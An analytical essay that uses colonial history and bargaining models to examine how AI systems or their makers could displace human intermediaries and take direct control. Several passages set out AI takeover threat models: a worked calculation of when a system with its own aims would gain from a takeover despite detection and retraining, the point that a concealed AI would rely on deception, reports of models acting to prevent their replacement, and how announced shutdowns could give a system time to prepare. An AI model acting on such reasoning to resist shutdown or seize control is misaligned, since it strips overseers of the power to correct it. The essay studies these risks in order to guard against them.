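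Two studies of posts on the social network X suggest why people fought for GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on the model for work, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion or friend. One user who had treated it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

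Wu's study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else could replace it. Only 2% of posts with enough content to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. Lai's findings fit this reading for many users but not all, because someone who has spent months fitting a model into their work loses something practical when it goes. Neither study can show how common either kind of dependence was among ordinary users, because Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and the accounts in Wu's sample posted almost ten times each on average. The campaign does show that a fairly small group can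 depend on one system, even when competing systems are available, and can make the system's maker change course for a while.

### Does the influence belong to the system or its maker?

OpenAI kept control of GPT-4o throughout. It removed the model, restored it and removed it again. Users could still choose from a menu of models, but in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might override their choice and switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative, so one group can have it when another has lost it.

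OpenAI need not have planned GPT-4o's influence. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. Anthropic found that when Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what they already thought. Training on users' approval could produce this tendency even if the system had no aim of its own. Most of the influence documented so far therefore seems closest to the case with no dominant party. The makers could still become dominant parties if they decided to use the influence they have.

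In November 2025, GPT-4o's users were campaigning to keep it running, which is what a system trying to survive would have wanted. That month, a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called it "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning that its behaviour did not match its makers' intentions well enough. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that attachment is a safety concern because a model that is good at emotional rapport can lead people to oppose its removal. There is no sign that GPT-4o was trying to do this. But a system that was trying to stay in use could benefit from the same attachment, and outsiders might find the two cases hard to tell apart.

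### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment*, an earlier paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a much broader argument about dependence than the Claude study, with which it shares two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. If AI systems do the work instead, that need disappears, and so does much of the pressure on institutions to serve human interests.

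People currently keep institutions serving their interests explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped to push states towards representation and public services.

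Their main evidence for what happens without that need comes from *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its population with AI could depend on its citizens even less, because oil states still need human soldiers and police officers.

Repairing the damage in one area could make it worse in another. For example, if workers lose their wages and the state supports them from taxes on AI, they come to rely on the state for income while the state no longer depends on them. This can happen even if no AI system has aims of its own.

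This resembles Robinson's account of empire, but it involves whole populations rather than a few intermediaries. Unlike imperial rulers, who knew they were bargaining, most citizens have never had to think of their labour as a source of political power.

The state's need for people cannot fully explain why it supports them. The benefits office pays people whom the state does not need as workers or soldiers, and many governments also support the very old. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people have votes, and relatives who work. But if voting protects them, the question is whether it would survive after the state stopped needing most voters, and the example of oil states does not settle that for established democracies.

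The best-known critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a rough guess that this kind of outcome is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong aims. Sceptics argue that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will keep their power. People who live on investments could have an AI manage their money, and leaders who saw themselves losing influence could change their systems' instructions. Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. People who live entirely on investments could lose everything at once, whereas workers who lose their savings can keep earning.

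Defenders also argue that formal authority can outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. Critics of this comparison answer that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. This history favours the critics and suggests that real power usually passes to some identifiable group. But the critics mainly dispute who would be dominant. If a few owners of AI systems held most of the power, as the critics think more likely, everyone else would still have little to bargain with.

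*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that shared our aims might make better decisions and give us more effective control over our circumstances. That could well be true of a single decision, but it is a weaker reason to give up the ability to refuse, because people would then depend on the aims of the systems, and of whoever commands them, staying good.

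Another objection is that people could deal with these problems as they emerge. Defenders reply that people may see a problem and still be unable to act on it, because a company or country that holds back alone may lose to one that does not. Honest AI advisers might help everyone agree on limits or help each side bargain harder, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. The GPT-4o campaign offers a little evidence on whether people would react in time. Thousands of people noticed a change within hours and organised against it, but they were protesting the removal of an AI system they wanted back. A slow growth in dependence would give them no comparable moment to protest.

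## When does it pay to replace an intermediary with direct control?

An office that cannot pay claims without an AI system has little power to refuse whoever commands that system. But whoever commands it may still prefer to leave the office alone, because they would otherwise have to replace the caseworkers' labour, knowledge and authority. Whether a takeover is worthwhile depends partly on whether the gains from direct control outweigh the difficulty of replacing what the caseworkers provide.

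### A simple rule

The rule below compares what the dominant party gets each year from keeping its intermediary with what it would get from taking over. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model or an estimate for any real AI system.

Keeping the intermediary is worth *V* − *s* − *pL* to the dominant party, where *V* is the value of the intermediary's work, *s* is the share the intermediary keeps, *p* is the chance that the arrangement fails in any year, and *L* is the loss if it does. It might fail because people revolt or a chief loses the taxes.

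Direct control yields *D* − *c*, where *D* is the value the dominant party would get by doing the job itself and *c* is the yearly cost of doing it. *D* will often be lower than *V*, because outsiders know less and people obey them less readily.

Taking over also has a one-off *switching cost*, *K*, which covers setting up a new administration, overcoming resistance, and the risk that the attempt fails. Against this cost, the dominant party sets gains that arrive year after year. If it values next year's gains at a fraction *d* of this year's, then a gain of 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total. Switching therefore pays when

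[(*D* − *c*) − (*V* − *s* − *pL*)] / (1 − *d*) > *K*

Suppose that *V* is 100, the intermediary keeps 20, and there is a 10% chance each year of losing 100. Keeping the intermediary yields 70 a year on average. If direct control would bring in 90 and cost 40 to run, it would yield 50, so the dominant party would lose 20 a year by taking over, even before counting the switching cost.

Now let *d* be 0.9 and *K* be 50. A gain of 1 a year is worth 10 in total, so direct control has to beat the bargain by more than 5 a year to justify the switch. That requires either the running cost to fall from 40 to below 15 or the yearly chance of failure to rise from 10% to above 35%.

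Smaller changes are enough if they happen together. If the chance of failure rises to 20%, the bargain yields 60, and switching is worthwhile if the running cost is below 25. So an empire might annex a territory after a moderate rise in unrest and a moderate fall in the cost of governing, when neither alone would have been enough. A higher switching cost makes switching less worthwhile. If *K* doubles to 100 and the chance of failure stays at 10%, the running cost must fall below 10. A rival empire could raise *L*, because a territory lost to a rival may be gone for good. Doubling *L* has the same effect as doubling *p*.

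The same arithmetic limits what an intermediary can ask for. If the running cost is 40, the intermediary could raise its share from 20 to 45 before the dominant party would gain by taking over. If the running cost fell to 20, the limit would be 25. Intermediaries can therefore lose most of their bargaining power as direct action gets cheaper, even while they keep their jobs.

The dominant party can also gain by waiting. If it expects the switching cost to halve next year, a year's delay saves it 27.5 in present terms (50 minus 0.9 times 25). In this example, direct control would beat the bargain by only 20 a year even if it cost nothing to run, so the dominant party should wait. A dominant party that is quickly getting stronger may thus leave a bargain alone only because it expects the switching cost to fall.

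### The cost of a failed takeover

The closest published counterpart to this rule comes from colonial Mexico. After conquering the Aztecs, the Spanish crown relied on the *encomienda*, which let conquistadors collect tribute and labour from Indigenous communities in return for defending the territory and converting its people. *From Conquest to Centralization* (Garfias and Sellars, 2017) describes the trade-off the crown faced in deciding whether to replace them with salaried officials. Direct rule promised more revenue, but it required spending on a bureaucracy and risked revolts by both the conquistadors and the people they had kept in order.

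The Spanish crown tried to curb the power of encomienda holders, colonists with rights to Indigenous tribute and labor, with the New Laws of 1542. In Peru, the holders rebelled, overthrew the colonial government and executed the viceroy, and the king backed down. In Mexico, epidemics and drought killed about 90% of the Indigenous population within a century of the conquest. This left fewer people to rebel and less tribute for the holders to fight over, and many holders moved into farming and mining.

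Garfias and Sellars followed Mexican districts at four dates between 1550 and 1645 and found that the crown took over from intermediaries faster where the population had fallen further. Districts that lost more people might have differed in other ways, so they also used tree-ring records of the droughts and rains that preceded epidemics to isolate the effect of population loss. In Yucatán, where the population stayed relatively dense and settlers had few other ways to get rich, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century. In their account, the crown took over mainly because doing so had become less risky. The intermediaries were mostly Spanish settlers, though, so the case provides little evidence about bargains with local rulers.

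An AI system with aims of its own could lose much more than the Spanish king did. If people caught it attempting a takeover, they might retrain it or shut it down, and it would lose all its future influence. Suppose the switching cost of 50 covers everything except this risk. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the running cost of direct control must be below about 7, rather than 15, for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the chance is above about 17%, the attempt isn't worthwhile even if direct control costs nothing to run. Oversight that would stop only one takeover in five could therefore deter this imaginary system.

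But that holds only if the system expects to keep its influence by behaving. If it instead has a 50% chance each year of being replaced however it behaves, and a successful takeover would end that threat, its informal influence is worth about 127 in total instead of 700. Direct control would be worth 500 even at the original running cost of 40, and the system would gain on average by attempting a takeover with only a 36% chance of success. A threat of retraining deters a system much better if the system can avoid retraining by leaving people in charge.

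### Why rulers intervene and then leave

The rule treats a takeover as permanent, but empires often sent in troops and then withdrew them. In AD 9, Germanic forces under Arminius, a noble whom Rome had made a citizen, destroyed three Roman legions. Rome responded with a brutal campaign from AD 14 to 16. The emperor Tiberius then recalled the commander, and Rome went back to managing the frontier through tribal leaders. It later made Arminius's nephew king of their tribe.

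*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) uses this episode to illustrate a mathematical model of why a ruler would behave this way. In the model, a ruler and a local agent deal with each other repeatedly. The ruler wants to prevent disturbances such as riots, raids or tax evasion, and the agent is better placed to prevent them.

In each period, the ruler either leaves the agent to keep the territory quiet or intervenes and does it himself. He cannot see whether an agent left alone works hard or does nothing. He sees only the size of the disturbance, and large disturbances are more likely when the agent is idle but sometimes happen even when he works hard. A ruler who intervenes also chooses how much force to use. Some force helps suppress the disturbance, but any more than that hurts both the agent and the ruler without making the territory quieter in that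 period.

Padró i Miquel and Yared assume that a hard-working agent does the job better than the ruler, who does it better than an idle agent. If they dealt with each other only once, the agent would have no reason to work, so the ruler would intervene. Because they expect to keep dealing with each other, the ruler can do better by intervening only after large disturbances, which the agent then works hard to prevent. The ruler still has to carry out the threat, even though the agent has probably done nothing wrong, because an agent who always expected forgiveness would stop working.

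If the ruler could bind himself in advance, he would threaten to intervene forever, because the worst threat is the one he would need to carry out least often. But neither he nor the agent can make binding promises. Using more force than necessary leaves the ruler worse off, so he will do it only if he expects the agent to go back to work afterwards. Otherwise, he would rather take over permanently with the minimum of force. Harsh interventions therefore have to end, and harsher ones must end sooner. Once the agent is back at work, another large disturbance will eventually lead to a new intervention.

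The ruler can make a punishment worse by using more force or by making it last longer. He chooses the amount of force at which both methods cost him the same for each extra bit of harm to the agent. Padró i Miquel and Yared then work out how three changes would affect his choices:

| Change | Force used | Chance of intervening after a period of peace | Length of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's work becomes harder | Harsher | Higher | Shorter |
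| Force becomes cheaper for the ruler | Harsher | Lower | Could rise or fall |
| Disturbances become costlier for the ruler | Harsher | Lower | Could rise or fall |

An agent's work might become harder because his own people hate him for keeping the peace on behalf of a foreign ruler. He then needs stronger incentives, so the ruler threatens harsher consequences and intervenes more often.

More surprisingly, a ruler with cheaper soldiers uses them less often in this model. Cheaper force lets him make a harsher threat, which motivates the agent more strongly, so the ruler can overlook more disturbances. Even the agent is better off during the peaceful periods.

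Padró i Miquel and Yared also consider a ruler who can dismiss the agent and appoint an identical one. If replacing agents is easy enough, the ruler punishes only by dismissal and never intervenes. An AI system, or a company that commands one, might similarly find it easier to look for a more cooperative official than to run the office itself. Each official would be in a weak position, but the AI system or company would still need somebody in the job.

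The model has historical illustrations but no statistical test. Besides Rome, Padró i Miquel and Yared discuss Israel's relations with the Palestinian Authority and Russia's with Chechnya, all chosen as examples of indirect control. The model explains why a ruler might repeatedly send in troops and still want the agent back. But they point out that its conditions never change, so it cannot explain how indirect control begins or ends. *Proxy Wars* (2019), a collection of nine case studies edited by Berman and Lake, adds that if the two sides' interests diverge too far, the stronger side must act directly or accept that indirect control will not work.

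### Coercion and administration

The result for cheaper force is a reason to divide *direct means*, the tools that make direct control possible, into *means of coercion*, which force people to comply, and *means of administration*, which do the intermediary's job. A gunboat, for example, can frighten a chief into collecting a tax but can't replace him as the collector. Rome had ample means of coercion but few administrators. It stationed no troops in Judea while Herod ruled there as a client king, but later had to keep as many as three legions in the area.

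Administration takes skills that soldiers may not have. *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire* (2022) concludes that a mission trying to establish political order should rely on agents spread across the country who can negotiate effectively with local leaders. Britain's district officers filled this role, but there were far too few of them to replace the chiefs.

Padró i Miquel and Yared's model separates the cost of force from the ruler's own skill at preventing disturbances. They examine changes in the cost of force but not in the ruler's skill, though their equations imply what would happen if his skill improved. The harshness and frequency of interventions depend on how much the ruler loses by doing without a hard-working agent, which is the difference in their performance multiplied by the cost of disturbances. Making the ruler more skilled therefore has the same effect as making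 disturbances less costly, the reverse of the last row in the table. He uses milder force and intervenes more often. If he becomes as good at the job as the agent, he has no reason to return it to the agent.

So the two kinds of direct means have opposite effects in this model. Easier coercion makes interventions rarer and helps preserve the bargain, while better administration makes them more common and eventually makes the bargain pointless.

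If the same is true of AI, weapons or hacking skills would not by themselves lead a dominant party to replace its intermediaries. They would more likely make the intermediaries obedient. For example, a supplier that could cut off a benefits agency's payments would have a means of coercion, and might get whatever decisions it wanted from caseworkers who kept their jobs but worked under threat. It would no longer need the caseworkers if it also had the means of administration, such as a system that could assess claims, pay them and handle the appeals. This suggests that people who want to predict direct control should watch how much of an office's work AI systems can do, as well as how dangerous the systems are.

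### Why empires kept strong local institutions

Some local governments were more worth keeping than others. Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues argue in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011) that the more centralised a weaker society already is, the more indirectly a stronger power will tend to rule it. They apply this to colonial empires and to the way modern states govern their regions. The reasoning, as Naseemullah and Staniland summarise it in *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance* (2016), is that conquerors are likely to exploit whatever institutions of political order they find. An empire that wins over a king with working tax collectors gets the whole kingdom's taxes, but it has no such ruler to bargain with where each village governs itself. In terms of the rule, centralised institutions raise *V* and probably lower *p*.

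*Continuity or Change?* (Müller-Crepon, 2020) tests part of this theory in Africa. In eight British colonies, Britain used less administrative effort and gave more power to local authorities where centralised institutions already existed. Where none existed, as in south-eastern Nigeria, the British appointed "warrant chiefs", whose power came mainly from the colonial decree that created them. The French colonies showed no such pattern. In a summary for the African Economic History Network, Müller-Crepon reports that about two-thirds of pre-colonial states under British rule kept an indigenous ruler throughout, compared with a third under French rule.

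France had more administrative resources, which fits the rule, because a power that can govern more cheaply has less need of kings. But France also had a republican ideology of transforming African societies and a standard plan for governing them, so it might have removed many of the kings even if keeping them had been cheaper. The comparison is therefore only modest evidence that administrative costs determine how an empire rules.

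By analogy, a respected and competent benefits agency should be safer from direct control than a failing one, because a dominant party would get more by working through it and would have less reason to think that direct control would work better. But such an agency probably also has complete records and clear written procedures, which an AI system would need to do the work without the staff. In Mexico, the Spanish overthrew the Aztec rulers and then built the encomienda largely on the Aztecs' tribute system. Good institutions protect the people who run them only while outsiders cannot operate those institutions themselves. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* describes how armed groups in eastern Congo learned to do so and gradually took over taxation and justice from village chiefs.

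### Where the models may fail for AI

The rule and Padró i Miquel and Yared's model both assume a single ruler who bears the costs and gets the benefits. In a benefits agency, the costs and benefits may fall on different people. A manager who replaces caseworkers with an AI system saves their salaries, but claimants suffer from its mistakes, and a future government pays if it has to rebuild the office. With the original numbers, a manager who ignored the switching cost would replace the caseworkers once the running cost fell below 20, rather than 15. A manager who also missed the drop in quality, counting *D* as 100 instead of 90, would replace them at any running cost below 30. The system's supplier could end up with direct control over claims without having planned or paid for a takeover.

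Competition between suppliers can discourage or encourage a takeover. An agency that can switch suppliers can punish one that oversteps, which makes attempting a takeover less attractive. But a supplier that expects a competitor to take over first has a reason to act early, even if it would have preferred to keep the bargain.

The players in the model also know each other's aims and burdens, and the agent can hide only its effort. Padró i Miquel and Yared note that if the ruler could hide how burdensome using force was, a ruler who found it very burdensome might use more of it to appear stronger. AI systems could hide much more. Rome's threats worked because the tribes along the Rhine knew who was threatening them and what Rome wanted. An AI system concealing its aims could not openly punish an official without revealing that it had aims, so it would have to rely on rewards, persuasion or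 deception. The cycle of harsh interventions is therefore a better guide to companies and governments that openly command AI than to systems acting secretly for themselves.

AI could also make the agent's effort much easier to see. In the model, the ruler has to punish agents who were only unlucky, because he cannot tell bad luck from laziness. A supplier whose software recorded how caseworkers handled every claim could often tell the difference. It would seldom need to carry out a threat, and its intermediaries would become more useful to it. AI can therefore make people both easier to replace and more worth keeping, and it is not clear which effect is larger. Popular discontent is also hard to fit into the rule, since it can make both a bargain less reliable and a takeover more dangerous.

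Finally, the models assume that the dominant party wants control. Naseemullah and Staniland criticise this assumption about states. A state may be able to control a place directly but not think it worthwhile. In British India, officials weighed the cost of governing each area against what they wanted from it. After annexing the Punjab in 1849, Britain governed its settled farming districts much more closely than its tribal areas, although the same chief commissioner was responsible for both. Independent India made similar calculations about its north-eastern frontier.

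For an AI system with very narrow goals, *D* could be close to zero however few resources direct control required. An agency's managers might still give the system the caseworkers' jobs to save money.

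## Does resistance end the bargain or protect it?

Resistance can make an intermediary less useful, but it can also make direct control harder. If a chief's subjects stop paying taxes, an empire has less reason to keep the chief. But the same people would probably refuse to pay the empire's own collectors, who would need soldiers to protect them. Unrest therefore makes both options worse for the dominant party, and it isn't obvious which it worsens more.

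Gallagher and Robinson thought that Britain used its power against another state only when that state was failing to provide satisfactory conditions for British trade or strategy and was weak enough for Britain to intervene. A revolt often causes that failure, but a strong enough revolt also prevents intervention. The revolt that preceded Britain's occupation of Egypt alarmed foreign creditors but could not stop an army.

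### Egypt, from debt to occupation

In the 1870s, Egypt was formally part of the Ottoman Empire, but its hereditary ruler, the khedive, had a lot of independence. Khedive Ismail had borrowed heavily in Europe to modernise the country. He sold his shares in the Suez Canal to the British government in 1875 and declared bankruptcy in 1876.

Britain and France responded with a bargain rather than an invasion. Foreign commissioners received the taxes set aside for the debt, and one British and one French controller supervised the government's income and spending, an arrangement historians call the Dual Control. Ismail kept his throne, and Egyptian officials went on collecting the taxes.

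The terms soon became harsher. In 1878, Ismail had to accept a British minister of finance and a French minister of public works. The new government put many army officers on half pay, they protested, and Ismail dismissed the two Europeans in April 1879. In June, Britain and France persuaded the Ottoman sultan to replace Ismail with his son Tawfiq. This removed an intermediary who was starting to resist, but Tawfiq owed his throne to foreigners and had less authority at home.

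Opposition gathered around an army officer, Ahmad Urabi. In *Egypt's Occupation*, Jakes describes a movement for constitutional rule and Egyptian control of the country's finances. In September 1881, Urabi's troops surrounded the khedive's palace and demanded a new government, a parliament and a larger army, and Tawfiq gave way. In January 1882, Britain and France sent a note promising to support Tawfiq. The note made many Egyptians fear an invasion and drew the army and the parliament closer together. The parliament claimed the right to vote on the part of the budget not promised to creditors, and Urabi became minister of war.

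British and French warships arrived off Alexandria in May. A riot there on 11 June killed about fifty Europeans and many Egyptians. On 11 July, after the French ships had left, the British fleet bombarded the city. About 25,000 British and Indian troops landed in August and defeated the Egyptian army at Tel el-Kebir in September.

Bierschenk (2003), in *Die englische Ägyptenpolitik Anfang der 1880er Jahre und der Imperialismus*, counts 66 official British statements between 1882 and 1924 that the troops occupying Egypt would soon leave. The last foreign soldier did not leave until 1956.

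The khedive and his ministers kept their offices, but a small staff of British "advisers", backed by a garrison in central Cairo, controlled government policy. Britain still needed Egyptian officials to do the work but no longer needed their ministers' consent. Jakes adds that the British shut down the few opportunities for political participation that had existed under the khedives. This presumably made it harder to hand the government back, since fewer Egyptians were learning to run it.

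The earlier revolt helped to replace informal influence with direct control, but later resistance helped to push Britain part of the way back. Britain formally declared a protectorate only in December 1914, after war had broken out. In 1919 Egyptians in towns and countryside rose against British rule. Britain suppressed the rising, but in 1922 it recognised Egypt as independent while keeping its troops there. In 1882 Britain could expect to win by defeating one army in the field, but in 1919 there was no such army to defeat, and much of the population was refusing to be governed.

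### Did the revolt cause the occupation?

Robinson and Gallagher returned to the case of Egypt in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961). In Bierschenk's summary, they argued that Urabi's revolt caused the invasion, and that a reluctant British cabinet acted to forestall France and protect the Suez Canal, its route to India. The cabinet planned a brief police action, followed by a return to informal influence. On this account, Britain invaded because a bargain in Egypt had broken down.

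Hopkins (1986), in *The Victorians and Africa*, argues that later research does not support this picture of a reluctant government responding to disorder or following France's lead. British interests in Egypt were large and growing, and both Conservative and Liberal governments had upheld them since the bankruptcy. Hopkins concludes that the causes of the invasion lay in Britain. Other historians have found that British officials in Egypt helped bring about the invasion after any danger of a French one had passed.

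Politicians were already arguing about the motive in July 1882. The day after the bombardment, a member of parliament asked whether the government's purpose was only to protect British and French creditors. The prime minister, William Gladstone, denied it. About ten days later, a junior minister, Charles Dilke, gave the official explanation, that Britain had acted because of the canal, where British trade made up 82% of the traffic. The canal clearly mattered to Britain, but the delay makes the government's explanation less reliable evidence of its motives.

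If Robinson and Gallagher were right, a calmer Egypt might have stayed under informal British influence, and people who want to avoid direct control should be careful about unrest that alarms the dominant party. If Hopkins was right, obedience might only have delayed the occupation, because Britain had more and more to lose in Egypt. To predict whether an AI supplier will take over a benefits agency, an observer who agrees with Robinson and Gallagher would watch the agency for signs of trouble, while one who agrees with Hopkins would watch how much of the supplier's business has come to depend on the agency.

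Hopkins's argument about motives seems more convincing. But British interests had been growing since 1876, so they can't by themselves explain why Britain invaded in 1882 rather than 1880. Britain had more to lose as those interests grew, and Urabi's movement made that loss more likely.

Hopkins's criticism also gives reason to be wary of the word "disorder". A parliament that wanted to vote on its country's budget threatened foreign creditors, but its supporters saw it as constitutional government. Similarly, a supplier might describe caseworkers who keep overruling its system as a quality problem.

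### Why bargains may work best at middling discontent

*Social elites, popular discontent, and the limits of cooptation* (Broman, 2021) models mathematically how discontent affects an intermediary's bargaining power. A ruler wants a policy that people dislike. He can force it on them or pay a respected local elite, such as the clergy, to make his rule seem legitimate. In this model, people can organise resistance without the elite's help, so the elite can offer the ruler only its approval.

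People resist when they expect to gain more than it costs them. Suppose they would gain *g* by getting their own way, resistance succeeds with probability *q*, and resisting costs them *r*. They will then comply without any persuasion if

*g* ≤ *r* / *q*

For example, if resisting means a loss of 10 and has a 25% chance of success, people will put up with any policy that does them 40 or less in harm. The ruler then has no reason to pay the elite. Above 40, he needs the elite's approval to keep people quiet, and the elite can charge more as people become angrier. But beyond a higher threshold, people resist even if the elite approves, so the elite suddenly loses its bargaining power.

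Broman applies the model to the Ottoman Empire, which governed its Orthodox Christians largely through their own clergy. He notes that an elite gains by exaggerating how angry its people are. In Mexico in 1545, one encomienda holder complained that merely announcing limits on encomiendas "had increased the insolence of the Indian population". Encomienda holders had good reason to say this whether or not it was true.

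Broman's *Indirect rule and mass threat* (2023) models the ruler's choice between indirect and direct rule. Some researchers had argued that rulers govern directly when mass resistance is very likely, and others that they do so when it is very unlikely. Broman argues that both can be right, because there are two paths to direct rule with different political logics. The 2021 model suggests why rulers might govern directly in both cases. An elite cannot deliver the obedience it is paid for when revolt is very likely, and the ruler doesn't need the elite when revolt is very unlikely.

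A little more unrest therefore protects intermediaries in a quiet territory, by making them more valuable, but could end their role in a territory close to revolt. Egypt in 1882 looks like the second case, since Tawfiq could not control his own army.

Intermediaries sometimes reduce the resistance that made them necessary. According to *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, village chiefs in eastern Congo helped make armed groups acceptable to villagers, and those groups then displaced the chiefs. Caseworkers who assure claimants that an AI system is fair could be making themselves unnecessary in the same way.

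But a bargain can collapse without leading to direct control. *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* (2026) links the warrant chiefs' poor legitimacy in south-eastern Nigeria to the Women's War of 1929. Colonial backing had also freed many African chiefs from customary checks on their power, so they had less need to keep their people's goodwill. After the revolt, Britain reorganised local government in the region around village and clan institutions. It still had too few officials to govern the villages itself, so it looked for better intermediaries.

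### Mexico, where the threat of revolt collapsed

The best evidence that direct rule can follow a fall in resistance comes from Garfias and Sellars's study of population loss in colonial Mexico. They measured direct rule by the share of a district's encomiendas that the crown had taken over. Most of their population figures came from questionnaires the crown sent to local officials, partly to work out how much tribute it could collect. They had up to 350 observations of 158 districts.

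The first analysis compared each district with itself over time, after allowing for trends that all districts shared. A fall in population of about 60% went with an 8.4-percentage-point rise in the share of encomiendas under direct rule.

That figure could be too low. Encomienda holders overworked people and took their food, so districts that stayed under them may have lost more people, which would hide part of the effect. The tree-ring method avoids this problem because the weather had nothing to do with the crown's plans. It isolates losses from cocoliztli, a disease that tended to break out when heavy rain followed a severe drought, probably because rodents carried it. By this method, a similar fall in population raised the share under direct rule by 29 percentage points.

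The estimates of 8 and 29 are far apart, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Garfias and Sellars suggest that errors in the population records weakened the first result. They also point out that cocoliztli killed an unusual number of healthy young people, who were the most likely to rebel. Both estimates come from the 2017 version of the paper. The *Journal of Politics* published the paper in 2021.

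It is also unclear how much of the effect came from a lower threat of revolt and how much from the loss of tribute. If the threat of revolt mattered, population loss should have had a larger effect where people could organise more easily. The effect was larger in districts with fewer languages and fewer separate towns, but most of these differences were too imprecise to rule out chance. Districts with mines, where holders had other ways to get rich, were around 20 percentage points further towards direct rule, though this estimate was also imprecise.

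The example of the mines suggests that intermediaries can stop resisting because they have better options. Caseworkers who can easily find other jobs may not try to stop an AI system from taking over their office, even if they think the takeover is a mistake.

A ruler who centralises power too early can make revolt more likely. *When State Building Backfires*, also by Garfias and Sellars, finds that reforms which strengthen the centre at the expense of local elites can make those elites less willing to suppress unrest, so a later crisis is more likely to become a rebellion. In an outline of their book *How State Building Backfires* (2023), they add that such reforms are especially attractive to rulers facing an outside threat. An AI company rushing to beat a competitor might make a similar mistake by stripping caseworkers of their powers while it still needs them to deal with angry claimants.

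In Mexico, people became less likely to revolt because so many had died and the survivors could not organise, not because they were happier with Spanish rule. Broman's condition for compliance can also be met in two ways, since people comply if they have little to gain from resisting or almost no chance of success. Low resistance to an AI system is therefore poor evidence that people accept it.

### Resistance by the public

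This history doesn't show whether resistance to AI in general would prevent direct control. By analogy, the effect should depend on who resists and what they refuse.

Members of the public can resist by complaining, suing, voting, or refusing to hand over their data. Resistance protects the bargain much better when it makes particular people hard to replace. Suppose claimants reject every decision made with the help of an AI system, even when a caseworker has checked and signed it. The caseworkers' approval then adds nothing, and a government that wants to save money has less reason to keep them. If claimants instead accept decisions only from a named official who can explain them, the government needs such officials, and so does anyone who wants to influence the office.

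European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. This protects caseworkers' jobs but may not ensure that they use their own judgement. An official who signs every AI-written draft unread could satisfy both the law and most claimants, and the public would have less reason to object than if the AI system had openly made the decisions.

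Public resistance can also help an AI system, as when users campaigned against the removal of GPT-4o.

### Resistance by intermediaries

Officials, engineers and other staff can refuse to do the work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the programme continued with other contractors. A refusal hinders the dominant party only to the extent that replacements are hard to find, so it works best when most of the possible replacements refuse too.

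The effect of a strike also depends on its timing. If caseworkers strike while an AI system only advises them, payments stop and the government has to negotiate. If they strike when the system already drafts every decision, the government may try issuing the drafts without their signatures. This could go badly and show how much the caseworkers were contributing, or go well enough that they never get their jobs back. Intermediaries who expect to need a strike therefore have a reason to act early, before their dependence on the system becomes their employer's best argument for replacing them.

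Less visible refusals may last longer. African chiefs gained a lot by disputing what counted as custom. Caseworkers could similarly insist that unusual claims need human judgement, at least until the AI system's records proved them wrong.

### Resistance by governments

A government can restrict AI systems or switch them off, a power that no colony had over the British Empire. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, but in November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better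 AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

Even a bill that never passes could affect the companies that command AI systems. A company that fears a ban has reason to avoid anything that looks like a takeover, but also to seek more influence over the people who would vote for the ban or enforce it. Such opposition might therefore keep corporate influence informal while making it stronger.

The effect on a system with aims of its own could be quite different, since a ban it could not avoid by behaving well might push it to act first. In some safety tests, AI models have acted to prevent their own replacement. The Anglo-French note of January 1882 alarmed Egyptian nationalists months before either government was ready to send an army. A government that announces a shutdown long before it can carry one out might similarly give a capable system both a reason and the time to prepare.

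This is a reason to keep the ability to switch off existing systems quickly and without much warning. It is not a good argument against banning dangerous systems before anyone builds them, since a system that does not exist cannot resist. The ability to switch systems off depends on whether the government's own offices can work without AI. If a country's benefits, tax collection and courts would all stop without it, the government's veto would be merely formal. A ban on more advanced systems would do little to prevent this, because an office can come to depend on a fairly ordinary system.

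### What happens if the workers cannot refuse?

All of these forms of resistance work only if the dominant party needs somebody's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI workers could remove this need. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, any of whom might refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer have to persuade them.

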